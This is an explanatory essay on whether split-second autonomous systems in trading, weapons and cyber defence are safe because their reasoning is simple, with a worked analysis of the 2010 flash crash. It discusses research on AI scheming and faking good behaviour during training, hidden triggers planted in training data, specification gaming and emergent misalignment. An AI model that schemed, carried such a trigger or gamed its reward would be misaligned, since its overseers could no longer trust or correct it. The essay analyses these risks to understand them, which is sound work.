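# Do split-second autonomous systems really involve only simple, bounded reasoning?

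## The claim that fast automated systems are simple and safe

Some automated systems have to act before a person could review their actions. A high-frequency trading program responds to a price change within a fraction of a millisecond. A warship's defences may have seconds to shoot down a missile, and security software has to stop a hostile program before it does damage. Each system has a latency budget, which is the time between receiving an input and having to act. When that budget is so short, a human can at most be "on the loop", meaning that the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it.

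One view is that split-second autonomous systems have time only for simple reasoning about narrow matters, so there is little danger of their developing aims that nobody gave them. The opposite view is that speed removes human oversight where money and military rivalry push hardest for more capable machines. People on both sides tend to conflate three questions: how complex a system's reasoning is, how far its effects reach, and whether a given failure came from a wrong aim or a more ordinary cause, such as a typing mistake.

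### Tightly scoped tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a careful version of the view that fast automated systems are simple and safe. They argue more broadly that AI, like electricity or the internet, is a powerful tool that spreads over decades and that people can and should keep under control. Speed complicates their argument. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess partly because people are slow, and that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. If most important work were like chess, people would end up deferring to machines everywhere.

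Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most work needs neither fast reactions nor long chains of rapid calculation. For the few tasks that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they write that "we are good at building tightly scoped automated tools" for the high-speed parts, while people keep control of the system as a whole. They think requiring human approval for every action usually leads people to approve without real scrutiny, or else makes the system lose out to a less safe competitor. To maintain that control, they put more weight on monitoring, fail-safes, and circuit breakers, which are preset limits that halt or pause a system automatically.

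They also have some evidence that builders keep consequential systems simple. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. They argue that safety is a major reason, since nobody can anticipate every condition under which a complex model will run. This evidence isn't about fast systems in particular, though. Predicting reoffending is slow work, and a builder who chose a simple model for a court might choose differently for a stock exchange.

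The essay does not make the full reassuring claim. It excludes military AI, including missile defence, because the subject involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. It also makes no claim about emergent misalignment, which is broad unintended behaviour that appears in a model after narrow training that did not target it. The full claim is therefore a reconstruction, which extends the remark about tightly scoped tools to weapons, markets and cyber defence, and adds a conclusion about aims.

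The strongest case that fast automated systems are simple and safe begins with their speed. A component that must respond in microseconds can do only a short calculation. Its builders choose the few numbers it receives and the few actions it can take, so they can test it far more thoroughly than a general-purpose AI model. A calculation that small cannot contain a plan, let alone a hidden one. People still make the slower decisions, such as when to switch the component on and what limits to give it. If all this is right, the systems that people watch least closely also need the least oversight.

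### The Pentagon's exemption for urgent defences

At first sight, American military policy seems to rest on similar reasoning. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon normally needs special approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins, and again from a slightly different panel of three before forces field it.

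Weapons that an operator supervises are exempt from that review if they fire at materiel, not people, and defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (a saturation attack sends more threats at once than the defenders can handle). A neighbouring clause exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft. In 2012 the corresponding clause covered only the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 text added uncrewed craft and networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the place it protects.

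The exemption's conditions concern who supervises the weapon, what it shoots at and what it protects. None of them limits how complicated the software may be, so a hand-written rule and a large neural network could both qualify. The exemption is therefore not an official finding that fast weapons are simple. The directive gives no reason for it, but urgency and the lower stakes of firing at incoming objects would explain it better than a belief that the software is simple.

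The Department of Defense still requires exempt weapons to undergo a legal review and realistic testing, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a weapon must go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The department evidently thought that a supervised weapon could still surprise its makers. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not show how the department judges their risk.

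The directive's 2023 wording may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would happen to safety if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. He was worried about friendly fire and about enemies manipulating a hastily fielded system to cause an accident.

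Pressure on review has continued since. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". An official who wants more time to examine a fast defence must now record the delay as a risk. The memo contains no instruction to make those weapons more autonomous or more complex.

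### The case for worrying about trading

The opposing view holds that algorithmic trading is a central example of AI risk because of three features of the business. A small edge over competitors turns directly into money, so firms have a strong incentive to improve their programs. They can also afford advanced methods and people who know how to use them. And the programs trade too quickly for anyone to oversee each decision. In most industries, at least one of these features is weaker. A hospital, for example, has reasons to want a better diagnostic program, but its doctors have time to check the output.

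An obvious reply is that the latency budget keeps advanced AI out, because by the time a large model produces an answer, the price has moved.

That is a fair point about the program that places the orders, but a much weaker one about the firm. The fast loop is the part of a system that acts within the latency budget, and the slow loop is the part that sets the fast loop's parameters, code or targets over a longer time. Machine learning can run in the slow loop for an hour or overnight, adjust the numbers that the trading program uses, and perhaps eventually write the program itself. An inspector who looked only at the fast loop would find a short piece of code and might conclude that the firm's system was simple. We can't determine from the latency budget alone how much trading firms use machine learning in this way.

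Competition also matters to the wider dispute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied to their essay that they had looked at the most conservative adopters, such as hospitals, when "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive". It names the military as one of the adopters that matter most, and points to $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies. It is unclear from the contracts what the software will do, and office work is very different from missile defence. Still, the group has identified a weakness in the essay. Safety worries have kept court and hospital software simple because courts and hospitals can wait, but in a market or a battle a cautious party may lose to a rival that doesn't wait.

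### Four claims inside one

Taken apart, the reassuring view makes four claims:

1. The fast component does little reasoning.
2. Its scope is bounded.
3. A simple, bounded component cannot acquire unintended aims.
4. Therefore the risk is small.

Each could be true while another is false, and different evidence bears on each.

A system's policy maps what it observes to what it does. The policy may be a fixed rule that people wrote, such as "if the price falls by two per cent, sell", and they can in principle read its behaviour from the code. Or it may be learned from data or reward, in which case people have to find out how it behaves by testing. The two kinds can run equally fast. A small neural network may need only a few thousand multiplications, which take a modern chip very little time, yet nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in a situation it has not met. "Simple" can therefore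 mean that a policy takes little compute or that its behaviour is easy to predict. The claim that fast systems are safe depends on the second meaning, but a short time limit supports only the first.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a good example of the gap from medicine, in which the failure did not require a clever system. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of the inputs used in training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized.

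"Scope" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a system's inputs and possible actions or to its effects. A trading program may have few inputs and only two possible actions, buying and selling, and still move prices for everyone else in the market. In weapons, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that the autonomous weapon now includes the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. A missile's guidance may be narrowly scoped while the system that launched it has a far wider task.

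The boldest claim is that these systems cannot acquire unintended aims. Misalignment here means that a system reliably pursues something other than what its designers or operators intended. It can arise through specification gaming, where a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, instead of going on to the finish line. The program could do nothing except steer a boat in a video game, and this narrow scope did not prevent it from acquiring the wrong aim.

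They think such cases are mostly harmless. They blame reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward) on a single objective over a long time horizon, and they expect agents built that way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. A fast system does not necessarily avoid that setting. The latency budget limits only how long the system can compute before each action, so its reward can still depend on results much later. For example, a firm could train a program that acts every millisecond to maximize its profit over a whole day, which would combine a tiny latency budget with a long horizon.

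Their second defence is that a badly aimed system would fail in low-stakes trials long before anyone trusted it with high stakes. Such trials should catch many faults, but they work less well against goal misgeneralisation, in which a learned policy keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a program trains only on game levels where the prize is at the far right. It may learn to run right rather than to seek the prize. It would then pass every trial of the same kind, and the fault would show only if someone thought to test it with the prize elsewhere, where it would run skilfully past it.

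The concept of emergent misalignment does not apply well to most fast components. Emergent misalignment appears as bad behaviour across many unrelated subjects, and a program that can only buy or sell deals with just one. It becomes a concern when a general-purpose language model does part of the work, either in the slow loop or in a fast loop with a looser time limit. Scheming, which means behaving well during training or oversight to pursue other aims later, requires even more of a system, and there is a separate argument that a short calculation leaves no room for it.

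Even taken together, the other three claims do not show that the risk is small, because a system with no aims of its own can still do enormous damage. Automated selling played some part in the crash of American share prices on 6 May 2010, and this can be explained without assuming that any trading program was designed to cause a crash or had aims of its own.

### Telling misalignment from other failures

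The reason a system failed matters a great deal, so one hypothetical program will serve as the example for several kinds of disaster. It belongs to a firm that owns shares, and it sells some of them whenever the price falls by two per cent.

- **Interaction failure:** harm that several systems produce by reacting to one another, though each follows its own instructions. A second firm runs a similar program. The first program's sale lowers the price, which triggers the second, whose sale triggers the first again, and the price collapses.
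- **Software fault:** the code does not do what its programmer meant. Someone types a minus sign where a plus belongs, and the program buys into a falling market.
- **Operator's error:** the program works and a person uses it wrongly. A trader means to let it sell 1,000 shares and enters 100,000.
- **Misalignment:** the firm replaces the rule with a learned policy and rewards it for the value of the firm's holdings at the close of trading. The policy learns to buy heavily in the last minute of each day, which pushes up the closing price and with it the reward. The firm wanted to make money, and the program makes a number go up.

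These failures can look alike from outside because each can produce strange orders and a large loss, but they need different remedies. Correcting the sign fixes the software fault, and a better order screen might have prevented the trader's slip. Neither would help with the interaction failure, where each program passes every test that its owner runs on it alone. In the misaligned case, the code has no bug, and more training on the same reward would make the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal.

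The distinction is not always clear. Narayanan and Kapoor count a system as misaligned when it works as designed or commanded but the design or command did not match what people intended. A badly chosen fixed rule, carried out exactly, might qualify under that wording. "Reliably pursuing" something is a stricter criterion, because the system must steer towards the unwanted result, so that it would find another way there if someone blocked the first. The two-per-cent rule does not meet this criterion, since it sells at two per cent whatever happens next. The learned policy might meet it, since it may start buying in the second-to-last minute if its developers forbid trades in the last minute and retrain it.

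The Department of Defense defines a weapon's "failure" to include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The list is explicitly open-ended, but it has no separate entry for a weapon that works as built and reliably pursues the wrong goal. Investigators who organise an accident report around such a list could describe a misaligned system accurately and still classify the failure as something else.

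## Whether a short time limit rules out scheming

A scheming system has to do the task its trainers set and also work out that doing it well now will serve some other aim later. Working that out takes computation, and a component that must act within microseconds has little time for it. A short time limit might therefore rule out scheming. Where some time remains, training that rewards speed might remove the extra computation.

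### The extra reasoning

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He describes three kinds of extra reasoning that scheming can involve. A schemer has to decide to play along, by working out that scoring well today will help it get something it wants in the future. It has to keep checking whether to stop playing along. It may also try to undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and then it has to avoid getting caught. A schemer can skip this sabotage and behave well until its chance arrives.

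Carlsmith suspects that deciding to play along is fairly easy for a capable model. Checking whether an opportunity to misbehave is real looks harder, because developers can set traps. Carlsmith compares the schemer's position to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep offering fake opportunities. Deception also generally takes more work than honesty. A murderer has to invent an alibi and keep it consistent, while an innocent person can just remember where they were. Carlsmith expects this extra work to matter most under heavy time pressure.

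Carlsmith then estimates how much computation scheming would use. The example is a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps (steps that must happen one after another) per input. If deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, and useful work starts only afterwards, scheming uses around 10/10,000, or 0.1 per cent, of the available computation. Scheming may also save parameters, because the schemer's own goal may be simpler to store than a description of what its trainers want. Carlsmith puts that saving at no more than 0.0001 per cent of a very large model's parameters, and so thinks the extra computation probably outweighs it. But Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and warns that training may not be sensitive to such small differences.

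Carlsmith's ten steps of reasoning would take up a much larger share of a small network's capacity than of a large one's. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured the longest chain of basic operations that a network can perform between one readable output and the next. For four of Google's Gemma 3 language models, they calculated upper limits of between 4,490 and 11,662 operations. Ten steps would be roughly 0.2 per cent of the smallest figure and 0.09 per cent of the largest. They also worked through a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its layers need two, four and three operations, or nine in total. Ten steps would not fit, and a step of reasoning surely takes more than one multiplication. For networks near that size, the argument that there is no room for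 scheming is close to conclusive.

The argument that a short time limit rules out scheming is weaker for a network with memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when a network passes hidden numbers from one turn to the next, the longest possible chain of unreadable computation grows with the number of turns. A flight controller that acts every 10 milliseconds gets 360,000 turns in an hour. If it carries enough information forward, it could in principle spread a long calculation over many turns without missing a deadline.

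### What fits in a latency budget

A rough calculation shows how quickly the feasible size of a network grows with the time allowed. It assumes a single data-centre accelerator card that can perform 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The card has 80 gigabytes of memory, from which it reads a trillion bytes a second, and each weight in the network occupies one byte. To respond to a single input, the card must read every weight once. That takes longer than the arithmetic, so reading speed limits how large a network can respond in time.

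If the language model has 10 billion weights and makes one pass through the network for each token (a word or part of a word), each pass takes 10 milliseconds and the model generates 100 tokens a second.

| Latency budget | Arithmetic operations | Largest network for one pass | Language-model tokens | Systems with roughly this budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1 billion | 10 million weights | 0 | The fastest trading |
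| 10 milliseconds | 1 trillion | 10 billion weights | 1 | Flight control; aiming a close-in gun; blocking a hostile program as it starts |
| 1 second | 100 trillion | 80 billion weights (memory is full) | 100 | Deciding to fire a close-in gun |
| 1 minute | 6,000 trillion | 80 billion weights (memory is full) | 6,000 | Missile defence at long range; isolating infected computers |

The last column gives only orders of magnitude. A flight controller that corrects its course 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so a ship's close-in gun has perhaps a second or two to decide. A long-range ballistic missile takes many minutes to arrive, which may leave a minute for a particular decision. Cyber response appears twice because stopping one program is much more urgent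 than disconnecting part of a network.

The figures in the other columns are optimistic because they exclude the time it takes to move data to the card, which could use up a 10-microsecond time limit, and the time a language model needs to read its instructions. A small chip on a missile might be a hundred times slower, but it would still be able to run a network of 100 million weights in 10 milliseconds.

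"Split-second" therefore covers very different cases. In 10 microseconds, a language model can't produce anything. In 10 milliseconds, a modest one can produce a single token but can't write out any reasoning first. In a minute, it can write several pages, so the time limit no longer gives much reason to rule out planning, including planning to deceive.

The middle of the table is the hardest part to judge, because language models can do some reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates this ability by how long the same tasks take people. Most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning, which a tight deadline prevents, but unwritten reasoning is improving too. Even at the low end of Redwood's 95 per cent interval, by 2030 models would manage tasks that take people almost ten minutes without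 writing down their reasoning. Those are frontier models, which would not fit on the card in this example.

### Selecting for speed

A second version of the argument is that training may favour programs that don't scheme, because scheming takes extra computation. A training process has a speed prior if, among programs that perform equally well, it tends to select the one that uses less computation. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reasoned that if a program works through complicated reasoning to answer "Should I predict well?", a smaller program could skip straight to "yes". The smaller program would do the task equally well and could never decide to stop predicting well. Christiano therefore suspected that the fastest way to solve any problem would be free of scheming, but he did not have a proof.

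It helps to compare three programs that score equally well in training:

- The **honest program** stores a description of what its trainers want, looks it up, and plans how to achieve it.
- The **slow schemer** stores only a simple aim of its own. On every input it works out afresh that it should please its trainers, and what would please them.
- The **fast schemer** stores its own aim, a description of what its trainers want, and a check for whether training is over.

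The slow schemer may need the least storage, so a preference for simple programs could favour it. It also takes the longest to run, so a strong enough preference for speed would remove it. The fast schemer is harder to remove. The honest program takes t(look up) + t(plan), where t is the time for each operation, and during training the fast schemer takes only t(check) longer. If the check is a single comparison, such as whether today's date is later than a stored one, it uses one of the billion operations available in 10 microseconds. The honest program is still faster, but the difference might be too small to affect training.

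A latency budget also discourages extra computation less than a speed prior does. Suppose a program has 10 milliseconds to act, and its hardest input takes nine. An easy input might take three, and the deadline does not discourage the program from using the other seven for something else. Only a penalty on average computation would do that. Parallel hardware weakens the deadline's effect further, because a side calculation on idle circuits causes no delay. Trading is a partial exception, since the first program to respond gets the trade, so owners have a reason to remove every unnecessary operation even when the deadline is not close.

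Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has doubted that developers could use speed to rule out scheming in general. According to *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of his argument, models that schemed would be slower than honest ones, but developers who pushed their models to use less computation would fall behind competitors who didn't. This objection has less force for split-second systems, because the market or an incoming missile sets the deadline and competitors' systems have to meet it too.

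Hubinger also offered a partial answer to Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). A minimal circuit is the smallest circuit that can do a given task. Some sets of problems are so varied that the smallest circuit able to solve them all may be one that learns, by searching for a policy suited to each new problem and then running it. Suppose the search produces a deceptive policy for one of the problems, which could happen because the quickest way to search for a policy does not necessarily find the quickest policy. Hubinger combines the set into a single task that begins by picking one problem at random. Doing well on this task means doing well on average across the set, so the same circuit is still the smallest that can do it, and it still runs the deceptive policy when the problem that led to that policy is picked.

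The proof depends mostly on its assumptions. One commenter pointed out that it uses no property of deception, so any other trait could take its place. Another asked why the smallest circuit would search for a policy when it could have the right one built in. Hubinger replied that as the number of problems grows, built-in answers eventually take up more space than a learning procedure. This is reasonable for very varied tasks. A flight controller, however, faces much the same problem every time and does not need to learn a new policy within 10 milliseconds, so the counterexample hardly affects it. The counterexample is more worrying for a cyber defence agent that has a minute to deal with an unfamiliar attack.

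### Behaviour that training has stored

Both versions of the speed argument concern what a system computes while it is running, but training can take weeks on thousands of chips even if the finished policy responds in microseconds. The policy can therefore hold the results of a search that it could never carry out itself.

A system can game its specification without complex reasoning at run time. A trading policy that pushes up the closing price only has to compare the clock with a stored time and send an order. It doesn't reason about its reward or about deceiving anyone. It buys late because training kept the weights that led to late buying, which scored better. In simulations, trading algorithms have learned to collude with policies not much more complicated than a table of numbers.

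Goal misgeneralisation takes just as little computation, and selection for speed may make it more likely. The game-playing program that always runs right needs less computation than one that looks for the prize. Both score the same in training, so a speed prior would favour the one with the wrong goal. A preference for fast programs could therefore protect against scheming while encouraging a different kind of misalignment.

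Training can also store scheming, in the form of a hidden trigger for bad behavior. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes models that behaved badly only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message. The researchers had put that trigger in the training data. Ordinary training doesn't reward what a policy would do after a trigger that never appears, so it doesn't particularly favor policies that have one. But a saboteur could add a trigger on purpose, and so could a scheming language model in the slow loop if a firm let it write or train the fast component. The language model would have hours to plan, and the fast component would only have to carry out the plan.

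Training can also store only a limited amount of reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that some tasks are inherently serial, because each step needs the result of the one before, and that no training method can compress the reasoning for them into a few tokens or a few hidden steps. A fast policy could store the conclusion "behave well until this date", but it could not improvise a safe response to every new trap set by its developers if recognising the trap took a long chain of thought. The checking that Carlsmith considers hard would still be hard, and a policy that relied on stored scheming would probably scheme clumsily.

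### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known experimental evidence that narrow training can have broad and unwanted effects, and it doesn't require planning at run time either. In the main experiment, first released in February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the existing model further) on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks, as one would expect.

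The researchers asked the fine-tuned model eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

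The effect did not appear in control models fine-tuned on secure code, or in those fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the code mattered, as well as the code itself. They describe the resulting harm as diffuse and not directed at a goal, which distinguishes it from scheming.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment in much smaller models. They fine-tuned language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. By Betley and colleagues' account, this produced misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The rate rose with model size in two of the three model families. On the card in the worked example, a model with 0.5 billion parameters could produce 20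 tokens in 10 milliseconds, so the time limit alone would not keep a model with emergent misalignment out of a fast loop.

Later work has made the effect look less uniform. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They measured each change in the rate of bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before), so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5.

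The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8's average may be low because the fine-tuning method didn't reach much of its unusual architecture. On the original eight questions, the insecure-code dataset produced an average misalignment rate of zero across these models, although discrimination increased on the larger test.

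Small details of the data also matter a lot. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model using risky financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the effect, and it didn't return when they trained the model on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned a second time. A developer who tested only the first version would have thought the fix was permanent.

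### Why small control networks are different

Research on the causes of emergent misalignment gives the best reason not to extend these results to a network that flies an aircraft or aims a gun. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used models' internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning to measure how close test questions were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was, the more harmful the later answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness in 12 settings. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the effect by about half on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

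Researchers disagree about what the fine-tuning changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a set of internal directions associated with the character a model plays. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to zero, while blocking random ones left it at 27.5 per cent. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character, because prompting a model to play one produces a different pattern of harm. On either account, the effect depends on what the model had already learned, and language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about good and bad behaviour.

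A small control network has no knowledge of human villainy for fine-tuning to bring out. The networks that fly racing drones, for instance, learn from positions and speeds, and they output motor commands. Fine-tuning such a network on one bad manoeuvre could well spoil others, because the same weights control them all, but that would be a flying fault, which testers could look for in test flights. Researchers also can't ask the network what it would do as ruler of the world. The smallest models in these experiments had half a billion parameters, and all of them were language models, so there is no direct evidence about control networks in either direction.

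In the slow loop, however, a firm could fine-tune a language model on its own careless code and then have the model write trading rules. This would come close to repeating the original experiment, no matter how quickly the rules run.

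## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. No news explained the fall. Automated programs did much of the trading, and investigators know the rule one of the main ones followed. The crash is therefore a good test of whether simple programs with narrow tasks are safe.

The staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released the official account on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). An edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives the sequence of events in Eastern time.

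### How the crash unfolded

The market was already weak. Investors were worried about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. selling had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 per cent. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders' unfilled offers to buy E-minis had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

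At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year the company had made a sale at least as large, using manual trading and several programs that together took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May.

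High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell constantly and hold very little, were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 E-mini contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought E-minis. At the same time, they sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

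From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini's price fell by about 3 per cent. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, but they traded nearly 140,000 in the process, over a third of all trading. The fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

High-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those few seconds. Waiting offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

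At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling during the recovery, until about 2:51.

A separate crisis hit individual shares at about 2:45, just as the E-mini was starting to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to pause after a large price move so that people could check what was happening. Many of these people then offered worse prices or withdrew from the market. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. For a few shares, the only quotes left were placeholders at absurd prices, which firms had posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. Shares in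 Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

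### A loop between selling and volume

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) summarizes the official explanation as a loop in which the first sales increased trading volume and the higher volume prompted the program to sell even faster. A small model shows how strong that loop could be.

Suppose that everyone else trades B contracts a minute. In minute t the program sells S(t) contracts, and total volume is V(t). Each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. Then:

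- S(t) = 0.09 × V(t−1)
- V(t) = B + m × S(t)

Substituting the first line into the second gives V(t) = B + 0.09m × V(t−1). If 0.09m is less than 1, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09m). If it is more than 1, which happens once each contract changes hands about 11 times, volume grows until the program has nothing left to sell.

The table shows the program's sales in each minute when B is 20,000.

| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Settles at |
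|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,962 | 1,977 | 1,978 | 1,978 | 1,978 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 2,772 | 3,297 | 3,580 | 3,733 | 3,913 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 3,744 | 5,844 | 8,111 | 10,560 | Never |

If every contract goes straight to a long-term buyer, the program takes about 38 minutes to sell 75,000. If each contract changes hands six times, it sells about 74,000 in 20 minutes, which is close to what happened. If each changes hands 12 times, it finishes in the eighth minute. The values of B and m are assumptions, so the close match in the middle case proves little, but it suggests that the loop could do harm without running out of control, since a moderate amount of reselling was enough to double the program's speed.

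The rule presumably used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. That works when high volume comes from many separate buyers. But when the same contract changes hands six times in a minute, the program counts six trades, even though there may be only one lasting buyer or none.

Price is not in the model because it was not in the rule. If the fund company had added an instruction to stop after a fall of, say, 1 per cent in five minutes, S would have dropped to zero and the loop would have ended. Prices might still have fallen, because other people were selling too.

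### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the official account the day after its release. The order was only 1.3 per cent of that day's trading in E-minis. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund company made less than 5 per cent of all sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that the exchange also argued that such trades were too small or too common to explain such an unusual crash. But the regulators found only two single-day sales of that size or larger in the previous 12 months.

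The 5 per cent share is partly what the feedback account would predict, so it is weaker evidence against that account than it seems. A program that sells 9 per cent of the last minute's volume will have a smaller share of the current minute's volume whenever volume is rising. If volume doubles, its share is 4.5 per cent.

The regulators' figures for long-term investors also make the order look more important. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the buyers bought about 50,000. The fund company's program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced, assuming everyone else had behaved the same way.

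High-frequency traders are also often blamed for the crash. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They sorted over 15,000 accounts by their behaviour in the three days before the crash. Among the accounts that traded heavily while keeping their net holdings small, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts net on those three days or on the day of the crash, so the fund company was trying to sell almost 19 times as much as the group would hold.

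The economists then compared changes in the group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and the pattern was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Slower intermediaries behaved differently during the crash and kept the contracts they had bought until after the exchange's pause. High-frequency traders seem to have made the fall worse by trading as they did every day.

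The study can't settle the question of cause because prices and holdings affect each other, and Kirilenko and colleagues avoid causal claims for that reason. It also isn't independent support for the official account, which drew on an early version of the same research.

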